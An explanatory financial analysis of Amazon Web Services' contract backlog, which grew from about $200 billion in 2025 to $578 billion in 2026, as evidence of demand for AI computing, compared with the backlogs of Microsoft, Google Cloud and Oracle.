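# Amazon's 2025 cloud contract backlog as a measure of demand for AI computing

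## What did Amazon disclose in 2025, and what does the figure count?

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud computing business. It rents out computing power, data storage, databases and artificial intelligence (AI) tools over the internet, so customers do not have to buy and run their own machines. Its customers include start-ups, government agencies and academic institutions, according to Amazon's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). AWS is one of three segments in Amazon's accounts. The other two, North America and International, include the stores and most of the consumer business. AWS brings in less than a fifth of Amazon's sales but a far larger share of its profit. For the second quarter of 2025, Amazon (2025) reported AWS revenue of $30.9 billion out of $167.7 billion, and AWS operating income of $10.2 billion out of $19.2 billion.

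Many large customers sign AWS contracts that run for several years. Amazon's backlog is the value of the services that customers have contracted to buy and that Amazon has not yet recorded as revenue. It was about $195 billion on June 30, 2025 and about $200 billion on September 30. Investors cared about the number because Amazon and its rivals were spending record sums on data centers for AI, and a large backlog looked like evidence that customers would pay for them. The strength of that evidence depends first on what the backlog counts. The backlog reached $578 billion by September 30, 2026, so readers can also judge the 2025 figures by what came after.

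### From a signed commitment to revenue

A customer can use AWS without a commitment and pay each month for what it used. Large customers often promise to spend a minimum amount over several years instead, usually in exchange for lower prices. Amazon records revenue as the customer uses the services, not when the customer makes the promise.

If a hypothetical bank commits to spend $300 million over three years, the backlog rises by $300 million on the day of signing and revenue does not change. In the first year, the bank is still transferring its systems and uses $80 million of services, which Amazon books as revenue, leaving $220 million in the backlog. In the second year it uses $130 million, leaving $90 million. In the third year it uses $110 million, of which $90 million uses up the commitment and $20 million is revenue that was never in the backlog. The process by which backlog becomes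 recognized revenue is called conversion. Its speed depends on how quickly the bank moves its work over and whether AWS has the machines to run it.

Accountants call contracted revenue that a company has not yet recognized "remaining performance obligations" (RPO). A performance obligation is a seller's promise to deliver a good or service. Microsoft and Oracle report their totals as RPO. Amazon's managers use the word "backlog", while its filings describe "performance obligations" in a note to the accounts.

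### The 2025 figures and the worry in July

The March figure comes from Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2025), the quarterly report the company filed on May 2. Managers gave the June and September figures on calls with analysts, and their remarks appear in MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q2 2025 Earnings Report* (2025) and *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The revenue figures come from Amazon's results releases.

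| Quarter ending | Backlog | AWS revenue in the quarter | AWS revenue growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | about $189 billion | $29.3 billion | 17% |
| June 30, 2025 | about $195 billion | $30.9 billion | 17.5% |
| September 30, 2025 | about $200 billion | $33.0 billion | 20.2% |

On the July call, Amazon said the June backlog was about 25% higher than a year earlier, which implies roughly $156 billion in June 2024. Game Industry Library's *Amazon 10-Q Q3 FY2024* (2024), a summary of the filing for September 30, 2024, gives a backlog of about $164 billion, so the September 2025 backlog was 22% higher than a year earlier. The backlog's annual growth therefore slowed between June and September, while AWS's revenue growth picked up. Over the two quarters from March to September, quarterly revenue rose by 13% and the backlog by 6%.

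Amazon gave the backlog more prominence on the October 30 call than on the July 31 call. In July, Dave Fildes, who runs investor relations, disclosed the figure only because Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore, asked for it. Fildes answered in two sentences and gave no breakdown. In October, the chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave the figure near the start of the opening remarks, directly after AWS's growth rate, and added that the $200 billion excluded several new deals from October.

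AWS's reputation had a difficult summer in between. Amazon's second-quarter results beat expectations, with revenue about $6 billion above the analysts' consensus, but the shares fell in after-hours trading. The Fortune article *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy unleashed a meticulous 8-minute defense of AWS' standing* (Del Rey, 2025) compared AWS's growth of about 18% with 34% for Microsoft's cloud unit, Azure, and 32% for Google Cloud. The research firm Futurum put Microsoft's growth at 39%, which is for the latest quarter, while the 34% is for Microsoft's full fiscal year. By either figure, AWS was growing about half as fast as its rivals. On the earnings call, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley told Jassy of a "Wall Street finance person narrative" that AWS was falling behind in generative AI and losing share. The shares may also have fallen because AWS's operating margin had dropped from 39.5% to 32.9%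 in one quarter and Amazon's profit forecast for the next quarter disappointed investors.

Jassy replied in part that AWS was the larger business, so the same dollar growth produced a smaller percentage. He put the second-largest provider at about 65% of AWS's size. This difference in size explains part of the gap in growth rates, but probably not all of it. AWS's quarterly revenue had grown by $4.6 billion in a year, while a business 65% as large growing at 39% would have added about $5.6 billion.

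Jassy also argued that AI was at an early stage, with a few very large model developers and applications accounting for most of the use. Jassy predicted that companies would eventually spend most of their AI budgets on inference, the running of finished models, and would want to run them near the data they already kept on AWS. "We have more demand than we have capacity right now," Jassy told the analysts of AWS, naming electrical power as the tightest constraint, followed by chips and by problems in turning new chips into working servers. Jassy expected the shortage to last several quarters.

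The backlog has some bearing only on the claim about capacity. If customers were signing contracts faster than AWS could supply them, commitments would grow faster than revenue, and in June they did, by 25% against 17.5%. Futurum's *Amazon Q2 FY 2025 Revenue Tops View; Profit Outlook Disappoints Street* (2025) read the $195 billion backlog as a healthy sign of future demand, though it found AWS's revenue growth unimpressive. But the same gap could open if customers signed for longer terms without planning to spend more each year, or signed early and increased their use slowly. Amazon did not publish enough to distinguish between these explanations.

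### What the note in the filing covers

In the notes to its accounts for the quarter ending March 2025, Amazon defines the figure as performance obligations "primarily related to AWS" that arise from customers' commitments to buy future services. The word "primarily" means that some of the total belongs to other parts of the company, but Amazon does not say how much. Analysts call the figure "the AWS backlog", which is a close approximation.

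Amazon discloses the backlog just after its unearned revenue, and the two are easy to confuse. Unearned revenue is money that customers have paid, or already owe, before Amazon delivers, mainly prepayments for AWS and Prime memberships. It is a liability and came to about $25.5 billion at the end of March 2025. Amazon introduces the $189 billion in commitments with the word "Additionally" and says they are not yet recognized in its financial statements, so they appear to be in addition to the prepayments. Most of the backlog is therefore money that customers have promised but not yet paid, and its value depends on their ability to pay later.

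The next clause limits the dollar figure to contracts "with original terms that exceed one year". The original term is the contract's length when the parties signed it, so a five-year agreement with two months left still counts. The figure excludes contracts of twelve months or less, however large or recent they are. US accounting rules allow companies to leave such short contracts out of this disclosure.

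Amazon also reports the weighted-average remaining life of its long-term contracts, meaning the average time they have left to run. It rose from 3.9 years in September 2024 to 4.1 years in March 2025. If customers sign longer contracts, the backlog grows even when their yearly spending stays the same. The increase from 3.9 to 4.1 years could by itself add about 5% to the backlog, which grew by about 15% over those six months. Longer contracts may therefore explain up to about a third of that growth, with the rest coming from higher yearly spending.

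Amazon warns that the amount and timing of the revenue are "largely driven by customer usage", which can continue past the contract's original end. Dividing $189 billion by 4.1 years therefore does not give a reliable schedule of annual revenue. If the bank in the earlier example used only $60 million in its third year, $30 million of its commitment would remain at the end of the three years, and Amazon might record that revenue in a fourth. Amazon does not explain in the note what a customer owes if it uses less than it committed to, or how often Amazon grants extra time.

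The backlog understates what customers will buy in some respects, because it excludes pay-as-you-go use, contracts of a year or less, and use above a committed minimum, such as the bank's extra $20 million. Use above the minimum could be large for a customer whose needs outgrow its contract. A start-up that doubles its AWS bill every few months without signing a long contract also adds nothing to the backlog, even though it adds a great deal to revenue.

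Amazon also does not separate AI from other services in the backlog. The companies it named as signing new AWS agreements in the second quarter included PepsiCo, Nissan, Iberia and the London Stock Exchange, which have old computer systems to move to the cloud regardless of their plans for AI. Brian Olsavsky, the chief financial officer, told analysts in July that both the generative AI business and the rest of AWS were growing. Jassy described the AI business only as "multi-billion-dollar", with growth of over 100% a year. Amazon has since given more specific revenue figures, reporting in July 2026 that its chips business had passed an annual revenue run rate of $25 billion (the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four). Such figures cannot be used to work out AI's share of the backlog, because the customers who spend most on AI may sign longer or shorter contracts than the others. Treating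 the whole $195 billion or $200 billion as demand for AI computing therefore includes an unknown amount of ordinary databases, storage and business software.

### How much did customers sign in the third quarter?

The backlog is a stock, like the water in a tank, and the news in any quarter lies in the flows. Leaving aside changes to existing contracts and movements in exchange rates, the two are related as follows:

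**closing backlog = opening backlog + new commitments − revenue recognized from commitments**

Amazon publishes the opening and closing amounts of the backlog, but not new commitments or how much of AWS's revenue comes from long-term commitments. Because both of those amounts are unknown, an outsider can work out a range at most.

For the third quarter of 2025 the backlog went from $195 billion to $200 billion, a rise of about $5 billion. Rearranged, the identity gives:

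**new commitments = $5 billion + revenue recognized from commitments**

Amazon (2025) reported AWS revenue of $33.0 billion for the quarter, and the backlog rose by $5 billion over the same period. If none of that revenue came from long-term commitments, because it was all pay-as-you-go, short-contract or above-minimum use, then customers signed $5 billion in new commitments. If all of it did, they signed $38 billion, enough to replace the $33 billion that left the backlog and still raise it by $5 billion. Neither extreme is realistic, so the true figure lies somewhere between them. Both backlog figures are rounded, which adds about $1 billion of uncertainty in each direction.

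A rough guess at the middle is about $17 billion in new commitments in the third quarter. This assumes customers use up the $189 billion backlog from March evenly over 4.1 years, which is about $46 billion a year, or $11.5 billion a quarter. The figure is more an illustration than an estimate. Customers who build up their use slowly would draw less than $11.5 billion in the early quarters, but dividing by an average understates the draw when some contracts are close to their end, because those contracts run down quickly.

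Items the identity omits could also change the result. If a customer replaces a contract with a bigger one before the old one expires, only the increase is new. Contracts priced in foreign currencies also become worth more in dollars, without any new signings, when those currencies rise against the dollar, as they did in the second quarter.

The backlog may grow very little even when signings are large. On the rough numbers above, AWS had to sign about $11.5 billion of new commitments every quarter just to keep the backlog level, and the $5 billion increase was less than a third of what customers signed. If AWS brought more data centers into service and customers used $15 billion of their commitments in a quarter instead of $11.5 billion, the same $17 billion of signings would raise the backlog by only $2 billion. An investor who looked only at the backlog would think demand was fading, even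 though AWS had delivered more that quarter.

Something like this may have happened in the third quarter. Jassy said in October that AWS had added more than 3.8 gigawatts of power capacity in twelve months and was earning money from new capacity as fast as it arrived. Quicker delivery would explain why revenue growth increased while the backlog's growth slowed. A weaker quarter for signings would also slow the backlog's growth, and the published figures are consistent with either explanation. Jassy also told analysts that new deals in October together exceeded AWS's total deal volume for the third quarter. The size of those deals is hard to estimate because Amazon had not disclosed the third-quarter volume, which outsiders could place only between $5 billion and $38 billion.

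## Which deals did the 2025 figures leave out, and what happened once they were counted?

The $200 billion backlog was the balance on September 30, 2025, so it naturally left out the October deals and was already out of date when investors heard it on the October 30 call. Jassy did not name any of the customers behind those deals on the call. On November 3, AWS announced a $38 billion agreement with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

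### Was OpenAI one of the October deals?

OpenAI's $38 billion agreement with AWS runs for seven years. OpenAI rents hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, and can add tens of millions of ordinary processors to run AI agents. AWS connects the GPUs, which are GB200 and GB300 models, on a single network so that they can work together. OpenAI (2025) said it would start using AWS immediately. The companies aimed to have all the capacity running before the end of 2026, with the option to expand from 2027. Spread evenly over the seven years, the agreement is worth about $5.4 billion a year, or 4% of AWS's annualized revenue of $132 billion at the time.

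The companies gave no signing date. On the next earnings call, in February 2026, Amazon (2026) listed OpenAI first among the customers whose agreements it had announced since October 30. This doesn't show whether the contract, which was announced in November, was signed that month or in October, so the link between OpenAI and Jassy's remark is an inference.

Microsoft had held a right of first refusal on OpenAI's cloud contracts, which required OpenAI to offer Microsoft the business first. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI inks $38B AI infrastructure deal with AWS* (2025), Microsoft gave up that right less than a week before the AWS announcement. OpenAI was therefore free to sign with AWS in the last days of October.

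The year-end backlog is better evidence. It rose by $5 billion in the third quarter and by $44 billion in the fourth. If customers used up about the same amount of their commitments in both quarters, AWS signed about $39 billion more in the fourth quarter than in the third. OpenAI's $38 billion accounts for nearly all of the difference, so AWS's other customers signed about as much in the fourth quarter as all customers had in the third. But Jassy had said the October deals alone were larger than the third quarter's total. If OpenAI was not among them, the other customers must have signed a full quarter's worth of contracts in October and then almost nothing in November and December.

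It is much more likely that OpenAI was one of the October customers. This assumes that Amazon had added the whole $38 billion to the backlog by the end of the year, and that by "deal volume" Jassy meant roughly the new commitments in the backlog.

### From $200 billion to $578 billion

Amazon reported a backlog of about $244 billion on December 31, 2025, in its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for that year. Its next quarterly filing gave about $364 billion for March 31, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported $496 billion for the second quarter, and EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $578 Billion in Commitments, Keeps $220 Billion 2026 Plan* (2026) gave $578 billion for September 30.

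| Quarter ending | Backlog | Change in the quarter | AWS revenue | AWS revenue growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2025 | $195 billion | +$6 billion | $30.9 billion | 17.5% |
| September 30, 2025 | $200 billion | +$5 billion | $33.0 billion | 20.2% |
| December 31, 2025 | $244 billion | +$44 billion | $35.6 billion | 24% |
| March 31, 2026 | $364 billion | +$120 billion | $37.6 billion | 28% |
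| June 30, 2026 | $496 billion | +$132 billion | $42.2 billion | 37% |
| September 30, 2026 | $578 billion | +$82 billion | $46.0 billion | 39.3% |

The backlog's $120 billion increase in the first quarter of 2026 coincided with a second OpenAI deal, which added $100 billion over eight years to the original $38 billion. This time OpenAI committed to Amazon's own AI chips, Trainium, instead of Nvidia's. Amazon says OpenAI will use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, measured by the electrical power the machines draw. The commitment covers the current Trainium3 and its successor, Trainium4, which Amazon expects to start delivering in 2027.

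Amazon describes the expansion in its March filing directly after the $364 billion figure but does not say how much of the $100 billion that figure includes. The contract lengths suggest that most or all of it is included. The weighted-average remaining life rose from 4.1 years in December to 5.5 years in March. To raise the average that much, the $120 billion of net additions must have had about eight years to run, which is the length of OpenAI's expansion. (Multiplying backlog by average life gives about 1,000 billion dollar-years in December and 2,000 billion in March, and dividing the difference by $120 billion gives a little over eight years.) The calculation is rough because it ignores the three months that the older contracts had aged.

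The next large addition came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and was already a major AWS customer. In October 2025 Anthropic was using Project Rainier, a group of AWS data centers with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. Its expanded agreement commits it to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Amazon's March filing reported that the companies had amended their agreement after March 31, so the $364 billion backlog cannot include the new commitment. Amazon first included it in the second quarter of 2026, when the backlog rose by $132 billion. Like OpenAI's expansion, the contract contains obligations about how well Amazon's chips perform, which affect how firm the commitment is.

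No single announced deal explains the $82 billion increase in the third quarter. Amazon (2026) named more than twenty customers with new AWS agreements, including Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce, Verizon, NATO and OpenAI again, but did not give the value of any agreement. One or two of these contracts could account for most of the increase, or it could be spread across many.

The three large deals with OpenAI and Anthropic made up about $238 billion of the $296 billion increase in the backlog from September 2025 to June 2026. Without them, the backlog would have risen by roughly $6 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and at most $32 billion in the second. These figures subtract the commitments that all customers used up during each quarter. Signings outside the three deals therefore appear to have increased too, though much more slowly than the headline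 figures suggest. As one sign of this, Amazon said commitments for Graviton, its general-purpose processor, nearly tripled between the first and second quarters of 2026.

### How much of the growth came from longer contracts?

A customer who commits to $10 billion a year for eight years adds twice as much to the backlog as one who commits to $10 billion a year for four, but AWS needs the same number of machines to serve either. Dividing the backlog by its average remaining life gives a rough yearly rate and removes most of this effect. The average reportedly rose from 4.0 years in June 2025 to 6.4 years in June 2026. The figures for March 2025, December 2025 and March 2026 come from Amazon's filings, and EconoTimes reported the 6.1 years for September 2026.

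| Date | Backlog | Average remaining life | Backlog per year of remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | $189 billion | 4.1 years | $46 billion |
| June 30, 2025 | $195 billion | 4.0 years | $49 billion |
| December 31, 2025 | $244 billion | 4.1 years | $60 billion |
| March 31, 2026 | $364 billion | 5.5 years | $66 billion |
| June 30, 2026 | $496 billion | 6.4 years | $78 billion |
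| September 30, 2026 | $578 billion | 6.1 years | $95 billion |

Between June 2025 and June 2026, the backlog grew by 154%, while the yearly rate grew by about 59%. Longer contracts and higher yearly commitments contributed about equally to the backlog's growth. The pattern was similar from March 2025 to March 2026, when the backlog grew by 93% and the yearly rate by 44%.

The pattern did not hold in every quarter. In the fourth quarter of 2025, the average life was about the same as in the spring, so the increase to $244 billion came almost entirely from larger commitments. In the third quarter of 2026, the backlog rose by 17% while the average life fell slightly, so the yearly rate rose by more than a fifth in three months.

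The yearly rate is not a forecast of revenue, mainly because customers increase their spending unevenly. OpenAI's expansion averages $12.5 billion a year, but Amazon will not deliver any Trainium4 chips before 2027, so OpenAI will probably spend much less than the average at first and more later. Anthropic's capacity also arrives in stages, and Amazon's March filing refers to "delivery milestones" under the amended agreement. The yearly rate therefore overstates what AWS will earn from these two customers in the next year or two.

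Mixing short and long contracts causes an error in the other direction. The yearly rate in December 2025 was $60 billion, so adding a separate contract worth $100 billion over eight years, or $12.5 billion a year, should raise it to about $72 billion. But adding that contract to the December backlog and recalculating the average life gives 5.2 years and a yearly rate of only $66 billion. The formula misses about half of the new contract's yearly value because the long contract raises the average life applied to all the short ones. The backlog contained many more long contracts in 2026 than in 2025, so the 59% may well understate how much yearly commitments grew. Without a breakdown by contract length, it is hard to know which error is larger.

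### What could an investor have predicted in October 2025?

Up to September 2025, the backlog had been growing by $5 billion to $6 billion a quarter. At that pace, it would have reached a little over $220 billion by September 2026, or $244 billion at the annual growth rate of 22%. It reached $244 billion in December 2025, nine months early, and by September 2026 it was more than twice that amount.

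The investor's revenue forecast would have been more accurate, but still too low. Growth of 22% would have put AWS revenue at about $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the actual figure was $46.0 billion. The backlog's annual growth had also just slowed from 25% to 22%, which suggested that AWS's revenue growth would slow too, but it increased in each of the next four quarters.

Jassy said AWS had signed more in October than in the previous three months, so the slowdown in the backlog was already over. He gave no amount, but the OpenAI deal announced a few days later was worth $38 billion. Even if other signings only replaced what customers used up, adding that deal to the $200 billion backlog gives $238 billion, within 3% of the figure at the end of 2025.

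They were much less informative about 2026. The original OpenAI deal was worth about 4% of AWS's annual revenue, so at its average rate it could add only about four percentage points to one year's growth. Growth rose by 19 points between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. AWS's annualized revenue rose by $52 billion over the same period, roughly ten times the deal's average yearly value. Most of the extra revenue must have come from other customers or from OpenAI spending well above the average early in its contract. The two later deals probably contributed little by then, since much of their capacity had yet to arrive.

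Another part of the October call gave a better clue to revenue. Jassy said that AWS had doubled its power capacity since 2022 and was on track to double it again by 2027, according to MarketBeat's transcript. The first doubling took about three years, or roughly 26% growth a year. If the second took two years, capacity would grow by about 41% a year. Jassy had also said that AWS was earning money from new capacity as fast as it arrived, and in Amazon's *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Olsavsky attributed the third quarter's faster growth partly to new capacity. If supply was holding AWS back, faster building should have led to faster revenue growth. Revenue growth did speed up, reaching 28% in the first quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported, and 39.3% in the third.

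The close match between 41% and 39.3% may be partly luck. "By 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of the year, and a gigawatt of AI chips does not bring in the same revenue as a gigawatt of ordinary servers. Still, in October 2025 the building schedule was probably a better guide to the next year's revenue than the backlog, because customers had already asked for more than AWS could deliver.

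By the autumn of 2026, customers were booking capacity further ahead. According to EconoTimes, Jassy said that customers had committed to most of the large allocations for 2027 and that AWS had already sold a sizable share of its 2028 capacity. He projected AWS revenue growth of more than 40% in both years. The backlog supports part of that projection. Spread evenly, it comes to about $95 billion a year, which is roughly half of AWS's annualized run rate of $184 billion. In June 2025, the equivalent share was about 40%. To grow as Jassy projected, AWS would also need customers to use their commitments faster than an even spread implies, sign new contracts, or keep buying a great deal without long-term commitments.

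## How does Amazon's backlog compare with those of Microsoft, Google and Oracle?

Amazon's $200 billion backlog, which Jassy announced on October 30, 2025, was the third largest of the four companies', although AWS was the largest cloud provider by revenue. Oracle, a database and business software company with a much smaller cloud business, had reported $455 billion seven weeks earlier. Microsoft's backlog was also far larger than Amazon's, while Google Cloud's was smaller.

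### Oracle's September announcement

Oracle (2025) reported on September 9 that its remaining performance obligations had risen 359% in the year to August 31, which implies that they were about $99 billion a year earlier. Safra Catz, the chief executive, attributed the increase to four multi-billion-dollar contracts with three customers and predicted that the total would probably exceed $500 billion within months.

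Oracle's cloud infrastructure business, which rents out computing power, had revenue of $3.3 billion in that quarter. Amazon (2025) reported $33.0 billion for AWS, ten times as much, in a quarter that ended a month later. Catz forecast that Oracle's infrastructure revenue would reach $18 billion in the fiscal year ending May 2026, then $32 billion, $73 billion, $114 billion and $144 billion in the next four years. Catz said most of this revenue was already in the backlog.

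Oracle's shares soared. The other three companies reported at the end of October, and S&P Global wrote in *Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft charge ahead on AI capacity build-outs* (2025) that they "seemed eager to crow about their own revenue pipelines" after Oracle's jump. Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said Google Cloud's backlog had grown by 82% in a year to $155 billion. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said its backlog was $392 billion, almost double that of two years earlier. Jassy also gave Amazon's backlog more prominence than it had received in July.

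The timing fits S&P Global's reading, but after the summer's worries about AWS, Amazon had a reason of its own to stress the backlog.

### The four figures a year apart

Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results put its commercial backlog at $677 billion on September 30, 2026, up 73% from a year earlier. That increase is consistent with Hood's figure for 2025. Oracle (2026) reported a backlog of $664 billion on August 31, and AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings* (2026) gives $561 billion for Google Cloud.

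| Seller | What the figure covers | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | the whole company | $455 billion | $664 billion | $209 billion |
| Microsoft | all commercial products | $392 billion | $677 billion | $285 billion |
| Amazon | almost entirely AWS | $200 billion | $578 billion | $378 billion |
| Google Cloud | cloud services and office software | $155 billion | $561 billion | $406 billion |

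The smaller a company's 2025 backlog, the more it added over the next year. The gap between Google Cloud, which had the smallest backlog, and Oracle, which had the largest, shrank from $300 billion to about $100 billion.

Much of Google's increase came in a single quarter, as Amazon's did. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai said the cloud backlog had nearly doubled in one quarter to over $460 billion. That quarter accounts for roughly half of the year's increase. Amazon's backlog rose by $120 billion in the same quarter.

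### What each company counts

Microsoft's backlog is the hardest to compare with Amazon's because it covers everything Microsoft sells to organizations under contract, including its Microsoft 365 office software. Azure, the business that competes most directly with AWS, brought in $33.17 billion of the $63.9 billion in Microsoft Cloud revenue for the latest quarter, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Based on the growth rates, Azure's share a year earlier was about 46%. If Azure had the same share of the backlog, it accounted for about $180 billion of Microsoft's $392 billion in 2025, slightly less than Amazon's figure. Azure's real share was probably higher, because contracts for AI computing tend to run longer than software subscriptions. Still, much of Microsoft's apparent two-to-one lead over Amazon comes from office software.

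Microsoft and Alphabet also include deferred revenue in their backlogs. Amazon calls this unearned revenue and appears to report it separately. Including it would raise Amazon's backlog from $200 billion to at most about $225 billion.

Alphabet's definition is otherwise the closest to Amazon's. Alphabet's *GOOG 10 Q Q3 2025* (2025) reports a company-wide backlog of $157.7 billion, "primarily related to Google Cloud". As of September 30, 2025, Alphabet excluded contracts with an expected term of a year or less, as Amazon does. It also excluded cancellable contracts. If Alphabet has since begun to count shorter contracts, some of the increase to $561 billion reflects the change in definition. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* lists Google Workspace, its office software, among the cloud segment's products, so the backlog probably includes some ordinary software subscriptions.

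A year later, Alphabet's company-wide backlog of $567.7 billion included $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns as a minority investor (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). That is about 3% of the total, too little to affect the comparison.

Oracle's figure covers the whole company, including business applications and software support, but this explains little of its size. In August 2024, before the large AI contracts, the entire backlog was about $99 billion. Subtracting that from the $455 billion still leaves $356 billion, far more than Amazon had. The better reason to be cautious about Oracle's figure is how long the revenue will take to arrive.

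### How quickly each backlog turns into revenue

Amazon reports the average remaining life of its backlog, about four years in 2025, while Alphabet reports the share it expects to recognize as revenue within 24 months, just over 55% in September 2025. If AWS's customers used up their commitments evenly over 4.1 years, about 49% would become revenue within 24 months. The two backlogs were therefore converting at roughly similar speeds in 2025, with Google's perhaps a little faster.

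The two companies' backlogs have since diverged. EconoTimes reported that the average life of Amazon's had risen to 6.1 years by September 2026. If Amazon recognized its backlog evenly over that period, about a third of it, or $190 billion, would become revenue within two years. Alphabet still expected to recognize just over 55% of Google Cloud's backlog in the same time, or about $309 billion. Google Cloud's backlog, though smaller, would therefore produce over 60% more revenue in those two years. The even spread is only an approximation, but it would have to be very inaccurate to account for that gap.

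The $309 billion is also more than Google Cloud would earn in two years at its present rate of about $123 billion a year, so Google has to deliver much more than it does now to meet its own schedule. Hardware may account for part of the schedule's speed, because sellers normally book hardware revenue on delivery instead of over several years. AlphaSense notes that sales of systems built on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, contributed meaningfully to the quarter's growth. Most of the backlog, however, comes from ordinary cloud contracts.

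Oracle's backlog converts to revenue far more slowly. From September 2025 to August 2026, Oracle's total revenue was about $72 billion. (This takes the $67.4 billion that Oracle reported for fiscal 2026, subtracts the first quarter and adds the first quarter of fiscal 2027.) Even if all of it had come from contracts in the August 2025 backlog of $455 billion, only 16% of that backlog would have become revenue within a year. The true share must be lower, because Oracle also sells hardware, consulting and new contracts. Oracle expects revenue of at least $90 billion in fiscal 2027. That is 14% of the $638 billion backlog it had at the start of that year, again assuming that all the revenue comes from the backlog.

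This method is of little use for Microsoft. Microsoft Cloud brought in more than $200 billion in the year after September 2025, so in principle over half of its $392 billion backlog could have become revenue by then. Business software subscriptions commonly last one to three years, which suggests that the software part of the backlog becomes revenue fairly quickly and the AI part more slowly.

Google and Oracle in autumn 2025 show how much speed can matter:

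- **Google.** Alphabet expected just over 55% of $157.7 billion to become revenue within 24 months. That is about $87 billion, or $43 billion in the first year if the revenue arrived evenly.
- **Oracle.** The five-year infrastructure forecast adds up to $381 billion. Since most of it was already under contract, the infrastructure part of the backlog was worth more than $190 billion. But the same forecast implies infrastructure revenue of at most $23 billion from September 2025 to August 2026: the $14.7 billion remaining for fiscal 2026, plus a quarter of the $32 billion for fiscal 2027.

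Oracle's infrastructure contracts were therefore worth more than Alphabet's entire backlog, yet they would bring in about half as much revenue in the next year. This estimate assumes that Google's revenue arrives evenly, but Google's backlog would still bring in more than Oracle's contracts if only a third of the $87 billion, or $29 billion, came in the first year.

Oracle's revenue comes late because much of the capacity it had sold did not yet exist. About two-thirds of the $381 billion falls in the last two years of the forecast, from June 2028 to May 2030. S&P Global puts OpenAI's commitment to Oracle at $60 billion a year, nearly twice the infrastructure revenue Oracle forecast from all its customers for fiscal 2027. Oracle had been renting space in other companies' data centers to keep its spending down. It now needed sites such as the gigawatt-scale data center in Abilene, Texas, which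 it was building with OpenAI and the investment group SoftBank.

Oracle is roughly on schedule so far. Its infrastructure revenue reached $7.4 billion in the quarter ending August 2026, an annual rate of about $30 billion, compared with a forecast of $32 billion for the fiscal year. The forecast increases are much steeper in later years.

### Backlog as a multiple of revenue

Dividing a backlog by annualized revenue shows how many years of sales, at the current rate, the seller has under contract. In October 2025 Jassy put AWS's annualized revenue at $132 billion, according to MarketBeat, so AWS's backlog equals about 1.5 years of revenue. The revenue has to cover the same business as the backlog, so the table uses company-wide revenue for Oracle and Microsoft Cloud revenue, the nearest published match, for Microsoft.

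| Seller | Annualized revenue, autumn 2025 | Backlog ÷ revenue, autumn 2025 | Revenue growth over the next year | Backlog ÷ revenue, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | $132 billion | 1.5 years | 39% | 3.1 years |
| Microsoft | $197 billion | 2.0 years | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Google Cloud | $61 billion | 2.6 years | 103% | 4.6 years |
| Oracle | $60 billion | 7.6 years | 30% | 8.6 years |

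The ratio helps show how much a seller has to expand to deliver what it has sold. Oracle would need to recognize $91 billion a year from its existing contracts to work through $455 billion in five years. That is about one and a half times its total revenue in 2025. AWS was already large enough to deliver $200 billion of services in about 18 months, if its customers had wanted them that quickly.

The ratio predicted growth poorly over the following year. Oracle's ratio was five times as high as AWS's, but its revenue grew more slowly. Oracle's infrastructure business did grow by 121%, but this added $4.1 billion to its quarterly revenue, while AWS, with the lowest ratio of the four, added $13 billion. Google Cloud had the second-highest ratio and grew by far the fastest. Four companies over one year are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a low ratio need not mean weak growth.

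Strong sales outside long-term commitments lower the ratio of backlog to revenue, because they add to revenue but not to the backlog. Longer contracts raise the ratio, even if customers spend no more each year.

### Why was Amazon's figure lower in 2025?

Microsoft's total includes office software, so differences in definition explain part of its gap with Amazon, possibly most of it. They explain very little of the gap with Oracle. Google applied the same one-year rule as Amazon and still reported a smaller backlog, so the definitions did not put Amazon at a disadvantage in that comparison.

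The gap with Oracle mostly reflected when the largest AI developers signed their contracts. Oracle had booked its big contracts by the end of August. AWS announced its first OpenAI deal in November, and its larger commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic followed in 2026. Over the year to autumn 2026, Amazon's backlog grew by $378 billion and Oracle's by $209 billion, so a simple preference for Oracle among AI customers is unlikely to explain the gap.

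Weaker demand for AWS may still have played some part, since a customer that signs later may have tried other suppliers first. OpenAI committed to Oracle before it committed to AWS. Microsoft had a right of first refusal over OpenAI's cloud contracts until late October, but Oracle won its contract while that right was in force, so the right alone cannot explain why AWS had none. AWS was also growing more slowly than its main rivals, at 20% against 34% for Google Cloud in the same quarter. Jassy blamed a shortage of capacity, and AWS's revenue growth later accelerated, which at least partly supports his explanation.

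The backlogs were a poor guide to this difference in growth. Google Cloud was growing much faster than AWS in September 2025, even though its backlog was $45 billion smaller. Revenue growth rates were a better guide than the ranking of backlogs to whether AWS was losing ground in AI. Amazon's figure was most likely lower because its largest AI customers had yet to sign.

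## Is the backlog good evidence that the spending on AI data centers is justified?

In October 2025, Amazon expected to spend about $125 billion on capital expenditure (capex) that year, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025). It spent $128 billion. Capex is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers, chips and power equipment, although Amazon's total also includes robots and satellites. In February 2026, Amazon planned to spend $200 billion that year, and in July it raised the plan to $220 billion. Jassy gave the higher price of memory chips as the main reason for the increase, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026), which means that much of the extra $20 billion pays for higher prices, not more capacity.

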